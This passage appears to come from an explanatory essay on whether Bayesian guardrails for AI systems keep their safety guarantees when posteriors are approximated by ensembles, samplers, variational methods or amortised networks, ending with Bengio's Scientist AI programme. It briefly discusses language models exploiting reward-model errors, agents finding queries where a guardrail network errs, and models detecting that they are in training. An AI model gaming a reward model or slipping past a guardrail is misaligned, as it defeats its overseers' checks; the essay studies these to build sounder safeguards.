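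This is a good reply if the guardrail uses the average harm probability with a threshold of, say, 1%, because a hypothesis with a weight of 0.00001 barely affects the average. It doesn't work for the leading-set bound, which is meant to hold even when the true hypothesis has almost no weight. But the agent in the slot-machine experiment could hardly act when α was that small, so an ensemble's inability to provide this bound may not matter much in practice.

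Another participant hoped that a posterior would let engineers choose how much weight a harm-predicting hypothesis needs before it affects the system's decision. The sceptic answered that engineers can already adjust the threshold of an ordinary classifier. But that threshold applies to the predicted probability of harm, not to the weight of the hypothesis behind the prediction. An ensemble gives engineers some control over the required weight, since a guardrail could block an action when one member predicts harm or only when five do. But an ensemble of N members can't resolve weights much below 1/N.

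### Networks that err together

The members of real ensembles are far from making independent mistakes. In the experiments of Hauptvogel and Igel, a single ResNet20 misclassified 8.2% of the photographs in ten categories, and an ensemble of 24 misclassified 6.2%. If the 24 networks had made independent errors, half or more of them would have been wrong together on only about one photograph in 10 million.

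Shared errors need not be dangerous if disagreement still warns of unfamiliar inputs. Abe and colleagues tested this with 13 ensembles, most of them with five members, on ordinary photographs, photographs from other collections and distorted ones. They split an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

uncertainty of the ensemble = disagreement among members + average uncertainty of a member.

In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the total is 0.50, of which 0.32 is disagreement and 0.18 is the uncertainty of the individual networks. Disagreement was higher on the unfamiliar photographs, as people had expected, but so was the uncertainty of the individual networks. When Abe and colleagues compared photographs on which the individual networks were about equally unsure, the networks disagreed by nearly the same amount on familiar and unfamiliar ones. Any differences were a few percentage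 points or not statistically significant.

Disagreement between the networks therefore added little warning beyond what the individual networks already gave. A single, wider network also performed about as well as an ensemble of four smaller ones, and tended to improve on the same photographs as the ensemble did. The ensembles did beat their own members, which is consistent with Jensen's inequality, but the results suggest that engineers can get much the same benefit from one larger network.

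Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a version of this for random-feature models, which are networks whose hidden layer keeps its random starting values while the last layer is trained. If each model has more features than there are training examples and is trained without a penalty on the weights, the average prediction of infinitely many models exactly equals the prediction of a single, infinitely wide one. A finite ensemble's predictions are also close, with high probability, to those of a single model with the same total number of weights.

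Since the members' average is the infinitely wide model's prediction, the variance among them is the expected squared distance between a member's prediction and the infinitely wide model's. It measures how much a larger model would change the prediction, and generally doesn't estimate uncertainty in the Bayesian sense. As the members get wider, they converge to the same function, so their predictions agree even far from the data.

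This result appears to conflict with the analysis of very wide ensembles by He and colleagues, in which the members kept disagreeing. But those members started from different random functions, and training preserved part of the difference, whereas the members in Dern and colleagues' analysis start with an output of zero. So the starting point of training can determine whether very wide networks disagree about an unfamiliar input. Dern and colleagues' theorem covers regression with a frozen hidden layer, and experiments with fully trained networks on house prices showed a similar but weaker pattern.

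Some evidence also supports using disagreement as a warning. McAfee and Barnes trained an ensemble on simulated climate data for 1850 to 1949 and tested it on simulations that ran to 2098 under a warming scenario. As the climate moved away from the training period, the ensemble's errors grew and its members disagreed more. The average uncertainty of the individual networks was a less reliable signal. This may depend on the task, because El Niño is partly random and high uncertainty is often appropriate even in familiar conditions, whereas most photographs have a clear label. Accuracy levelled off once the ensemble included around 10 to 20 of the 100 networks.

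Shared errors matter most when a model is trained in a way that can exploit them. Developers often train language models to produce answers that score highly with a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer. The language model may then learn to produce bad answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduced this problem. Ensembles whose members had separate pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, did better than those whose members differed only in the final stage. But even these ensembles didn't eliminate the problem, because their members shared some errors and could all score the same bad answer highly.

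## Do the guarantees survive when the posterior is only approximated?

Most of the Bayesian results, including the harm bound, assume exact posterior weights, so they need a further argument before they apply to an approximation. Ensembles are one substitute for a posterior that nobody can compute exactly. Other substitutes follow Bayes' rule more closely, and some of these have their own guarantees.

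### Why exact inference is out of reach

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks (diagrams of which variables depend directly on which others, not neural networks) is NP-hard, so an efficient method would also solve many other problems for which nobody has found one. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that estimating a probability in such a network to within any fixed error below 0.5 is also NP-hard. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5.

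To see why, imagine a lock with 100 switches and a list of rules about which settings open it. If the lock is broken, it opens at any setting, and the prior probability that it is broken is 2⁻²⁰⁰. Someone sets the switches at random and the lock opens. If at least one setting satisfies the rules, a working lock had at least a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of opening, so the lock almost certainly works. If no setting satisfies them, the lock is certainly broken. Anyone who could estimate to within 0.4 the probability that the lock is broken could therefore tell whether the rules can be satisfied, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

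These are worst-case results. For two coins, inference takes a few multiplications, and some much larger classes have efficient methods as well.

### Monte Carlo sampling

Monte Carlo methods move from one hypothesis to another in random steps, and in the long run they visit each region in proportion to its posterior weight. How long a run must be is harder to determine. *Log-Concave Coupling for Sampling Neural Net Posteriors* (2024) explains that proofs of fast sampling have focused on log-concave distributions, roughly those with a single smooth peak. A network's posterior often has many peaks. If the networks between two peaks fit the data 30 nats worse, a simple sampler may need around 10 trillion steps to cross from one peak to the other.

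McDonald and Barron (2024), in *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling*, avoid this problem for some networks with one hidden layer. For each pair of a neuron and a training example, they add a variable equal to the neuron's input on that example plus random noise. Given these variables, the distribution of the weights is log-concave. If the network has enough weights relative to the data, the distribution of the added variables is log-concave too. A sampler can then draw the added variables first and the weights second, without crossing between peaks.

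For K neurons, d inputs and N examples, the theorem requires

Kd ≥ A(βN)² and K[ln(2Kd) + ln(1/δ)] ≤ βN.

Here β sets how much weight the data get, δ is at most 0.05, and A depends on the type of neuron and the size of the outputs. With tanh neurons and all outputs between −1 and 1, A is about 480. At β = 1, a network that learns from 1,000 examples can then have at most 42 neurons, and every input must contain at least 11 million numbers. Reducing β to 0.1 lowers the minimum input size to about a million numbers, with five neurons.

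The theorem guarantees fast sampling but not good predictions. McDonald had proved error bounds for a similar posterior whose weights lie on a grid, but those bounds require a coarser grid than fast sampling allows. McDonald and Barron say they could not get both guarantees at once. Even so, theory is further along for sampling than for training here, because they know of no optimisation method that provably fits such networks in a reasonable number of steps when there are fewer neurons than examples.

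In practice, people run Monte Carlo methods without such guarantees. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to fit a curve to 500 noisy points. Going from one hidden layer to six multiplied the running time by more than 15 with one type of neuron and more than 30 with another. When they trained networks on the middle of the curve and tested them on the ends, the wide networks were so overconfident that their intervals almost never contained the truth. This may be because the chains explored the posterior badly.

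### Fitting a simpler distribution

Variational inference avoids long runs by choosing a distribution q from a simple family to minimise KL(q ‖ posterior). This divergence is large if q includes networks that are all but impossible under the posterior, but small if q only leaves out networks with little posterior weight. If q matches the posterior except that it omits hypotheses with a combined weight of r, the divergence is −ln(1 − r). Leaving out 0.1% of the posterior gives a divergence of only 0.001 nats, even if that 0.1% contains every hypothesis that predicts a disaster.

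The most common variational family treats all the weights as independent. For very wide networks with certain types of neuron, the best approximation in this family reverts to the prior regardless of the data. Sheinkman and Wade observed this with 1,000 and 2,000 sigmoid neurons. ReLU networks did not have the problem, and their variational intervals were often more realistic than those from Monte Carlo and took much less computation. A family that allows dependence between weights would have taken at least a hundred times as long as Monte Carlo in the wider networks.

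Guarantees about average error survive this kind of approximation fairly well. Badr-Eddine Chérief-Abdellatif proved in 2020 that variational approximations for sparse deep networks can learn at nearly the same rate as the exact posterior, provided the optimiser finds the best member of the variational family. PAC-Bayes bounds don't require q to be close to the posterior.

### Training a network to report the posterior

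In amortised inference, a network learns to output posterior probabilities directly. Training takes a lot of compute, but afterwards each query takes only one pass through the network.

Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced prior-fitted networks in 2021. Their method draws a hypothesis from the prior, uses it to generate an artificial dataset, hides one observation and trains the network to predict it. With log loss, the best possible network gives exactly the Bayes mixture's prediction. In the coin example, the training data would include many pairs of heads, some from fair coins and some from biased ones, and the network would learn to give heads a probability of 0.81 on the next toss.

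TabPFN, a network of this kind for tables of data, appeared in *Nature* in January 2025. On classification tasks with up to 10,000 examples, it outperformed in 2.8 seconds a combination of the strongest rival methods tuned for four hours. This is good evidence that the method predicts well, but not that it is accurate about rare hypotheses. If a hypothesis has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, only about one in a million of the artificial datasets used to train the network comes from it.

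Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, sample hypotheses instead of predictions. They build each hypothesis in steps, for example by adding one arrow at a time to a diagram of causes. If there is only one way to build each hypothesis, training aims for

Z × P(network builds h) = P(D | h) P(h)

for every h, where Z is a number that the network also learns. The right side is easy to compute, and if the equation holds for all hypotheses, the network samples from the exact posterior and Z equals P(D). After two heads, the right sides are 0.125 for the fair coin and 0.405 for the biased one. The solution is Z = 0.53, with probabilities of 0.24 and 0.76.

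Unlike log loss, the error in this equation is zero at the exact answer, so developers can see how far off the network is on the hypotheses they check. But they can't check every hypothesis. Suppose a third coin always lands heads and all three coins have equal priors. After two heads, the third coin has the highest posterior, 0.49. If the network never builds it, the equation can still hold exactly for the other two, with Z = 0.35, and the error measured on the network's own samples would be zero.

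In Bengio's view, set out in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, the most serious danger is a missing mode, where the network leaves out a hypothesis that the true posterior supports. If the network includes a false hypothesis, the guardrail may become too cautious, but developers can test that hypothesis against the data. He argues that slightly wrong weights on the hypotheses are also manageable, because developers can estimate the size of the mistake from the training error.

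### How small errors affect a safety guarantee

Suppose a network's answer differs from the exact posterior probability by a KL divergence of 0.0002 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the two probabilities are at most 0.01 apart, which is harmless for ordinary prediction. If the network loses an extra 0.0002 nats on each of a million predictions, its regret rises by 200 nats, but its forecasts are still almost as good on average as the exact ones.

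An estimate that may be off by 0.01 can't certify a risk of one in a million. Pinsker's inequality overstates the possible error for small probabilities, so a direct calculation is fairer. If the network's estimate is one in a million and its expected extra log loss under the exact posterior is 0.0002 nats, the exact probability can be as high as 1 in 16,000, more than 60 times the permitted risk. To guarantee that the exact probability is at most double the network's estimate, the expected extra log loss would have to be below about 0.0000004 nats.

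In practice, the 0.0002 would be an average over many queries, which would make the guarantee much weaker. The network could be exactly right on all but one query in 70,000, and on that one assign a probability of one in a million to a disaster that is certain to happen.

The leading-set bound in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent* is even more sensitive to approximation error. Its leading set may have to include hypotheses with weights of 0.00001 or less, but an approximation within 0.01 of the posterior in total variation can drop any hypothesis with a weight below 0.01. The bound requires even very small weights to be correct to within some factor.

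Part of the harm argument survives, because the supermartingale proof works for any forecaster whose probabilities add up to one, not only the exact mixture. If a guardrail applies the earlier log-loss test with an approximate learner in place of the mixture, then with probability at least 1 − δ it still never discards the true hypothesis. A bad approximation has a higher loss, so the guardrail discards fewer false hypotheses. Finding the most pessimistic remaining hypothesis is no easier than before.

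### Errors on unusual queries

Developers measure the approximating network's error on training queries, but a guardrail matters most on queries that may look different. Any claim about the error on those queries requires a generalisation guarantee for the network, which is an ordinary one trained by gradient descent. The Bayesian guarantee would then depend on the kind of bound it was supposed to improve on, and an agent that exploits the network's errors would make the problem worse.

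Bengio again argues mainly that more computing power reduces these errors, because it lets developers generate more training queries. Developers can also concentrate training on the important queries, and Bengio and colleagues require safety queries to receive at least a fixed share of the training weight. If that share is 10% and the average loss over all queries is 0.0002, the average loss on safety queries is at most 0.002. This bound is useful, but it limits only the average loss, and an agent may find queries that the developers did not think to generate.

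Bengio and colleagues also propose a safety margin, under which the guardrail blocks an action whenever the estimated risk plus the possible error exceeds the threshold. With a possible error of 0.01 and a threshold of one in a million, the guardrail would block every action. The margin helps only when the error is small compared with the threshold.

Another answer is to use more computation on difficult cases. Bengio compares this to AlphaGo, which improves on its network's first guess by searching through possible moves. A guardrail could search for plausible hypotheses that predict harm, using a more exploratory sampler than the network. The search could start from every theory in the scientific literature, and the guardrail can calculate how well any hypothesis it finds fits the data. The system might then miss only theories that humans have also missed.

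That would improve on sampling from the network alone, though a failed search doesn't prove that no such hypothesis exists. Bengio would prefer a mathematical proof that none does, an approach that his collaborator David Dalrymple is exploring. But the hardness results suggest that no efficient method can produce such a proof for every query.

### Do sequence models behave like Bayesian learners?

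A language model's training resembles that of a prior-fitted network. Each document comes from an unknown source, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. In theory, the best predictor is a Bayes mixture over the possible sources. The question is how closely trained models approximate this mixture.

Neural networks can approximate the posterior very closely on small tasks. In 2025, Naman Agarwal, Siddhartha Dalal and Vishal Misra trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on problems with a known exact posterior. The transformers' uncertainty matched the posterior's to within about 0.001 to 0.0001 bits, a far closer match than simpler networks of similar size achieved. But the researchers trained the models on this same kind of problem and measured average rather than worst-case agreement.

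In 2025, Ritwik Gupta and colleagues tested several ordinary language models on predicting tosses of biased coins. The models started with poor priors, but as they were given more tosses, they updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

A stricter test uses the martingale property, which means that a Bayesian learner's current forecast equals the average of its possible next forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. In the coin example, the forecast of heads after two heads is 0.81. It would rise to 0.84 after another head and fall to 0.66 after a tail, and the weighted average of these is again 0.81. Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes applied such tests to several language models in 2024 and found violations even on simple data such as coin tosses. They concluded that the models' learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian.

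In 2025, Zhonghao He and colleagues found another violation in models that reason step by step before answering. A model's initial belief predicted the direction in which reasoning would shift it, and reasoning tended to strengthen that belief. A guardrail that reasoned this way could, without any new evidence, become more confident that an action is safe.

Training can reduce such failures. Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2025) had language models recommend flights to users with unknown preferences, and most models improved little after the first round of feedback. After being trained to imitate an exact Bayesian assistant, the models updated much better, including on some tasks they hadn't been trained on. So a sequence model can learn to approximate Bayesian predictions, but ordinary training doesn't ensure it.

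### A Bayesian output layer

Developers could also keep a trained network fixed and do Bayesian inference only on a small layer on top. The sceptic in the 2024 exchange expected this to provide almost all the benefits of doing Bayesian inference on the whole network. In the simplest version, the network turns each input into a list of features, and Bayesian logistic regression predicts harm from them. With a Gaussian prior, the posterior is log-concave, so sampling from it is fast and well understood.

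Kakade and Ng's regret bound, which was of little use for a network with a billion parameters, also becomes useful again. For a layer with 4,096 features, scaled as the theorem requires, the bound's logarithmic term is about 11,300 nats over a million predictions, or 0.011 nats per prediction.

This compares the learner only with other output layers on the same features. If the network gives a dangerous situation and a safe one the same features, every output layer treats them alike, and the posterior contains no sign of the problem. In the tank example, if the network had learned only how dark the sky was, the Bayesian layer would have no other information to use. There is little evidence about how much the method helps in practice. A participant in the exchange recalled that someone had tried it on a large language model in 2021 and found no improvement over an ensemble, at least on the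 tasks tested.

### What the Scientist AI programme has proved and built

The Scientist AI of Bengio and colleagues is the most ambitious plan for amortised inference. Its predictor estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. Before training, software converts most text into records of who said what. The predictor then treats "the author wrote X" as an observation and "X is true" as a hidden fact to be estimated. It is meant to explain what people say without simply repeating it. For difficult questions, a second model proposes hidden facts that might be relevant, and the system averages over them. The 2026 paper sets out what the conversion software must do but doesn't provide a finished algorithm.

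The paper's accuracy result is that confident answers unsupported by the exact posterior become rarer as training continues. The proof is short because it assumes the generalisation guarantee at issue in the objection, namely that the predictor converges to the posterior on the queries it receives in use. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may be overconfident on some rare queries.

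Their safety theorem tolerates errors, provided they don't combine to cause severe harm. In one example, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm requires it to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors with similar training loss made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

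Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the example makes the argument look stronger than it is. If a single misunderstanding about mental illness caused all 10,000 mistakes, the share might be close to 1%. Their appendix recognises a version of this problem, noting that dangerous predictors are no longer rare if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training loss.

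The paper suggests looking for dangerous predictors among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not confirm it. The paper also gives a simpler result that does not rely on the claim about training. If the predictor converges to the exact posterior, and a guardrail using that posterior would be safe over the whole deployment, then the real system becomes safe in the limit. This result does not specify how much computing is enough.

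By late 2026, LawZero had published arguments and related experiments, but no results from a trained Scientist AI. Its *Research* page describes a non-technical overview of the design, the 2025 paper that introduced the programme, and an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In that experiment, the models could often identify which sentence's internal processing the researchers had disturbed. This bears on whether models might detect that they are in training.

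In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. The predictor would then be queried about actions chosen by those models, so developers would have to test whether it stays close to the posterior on those actions.
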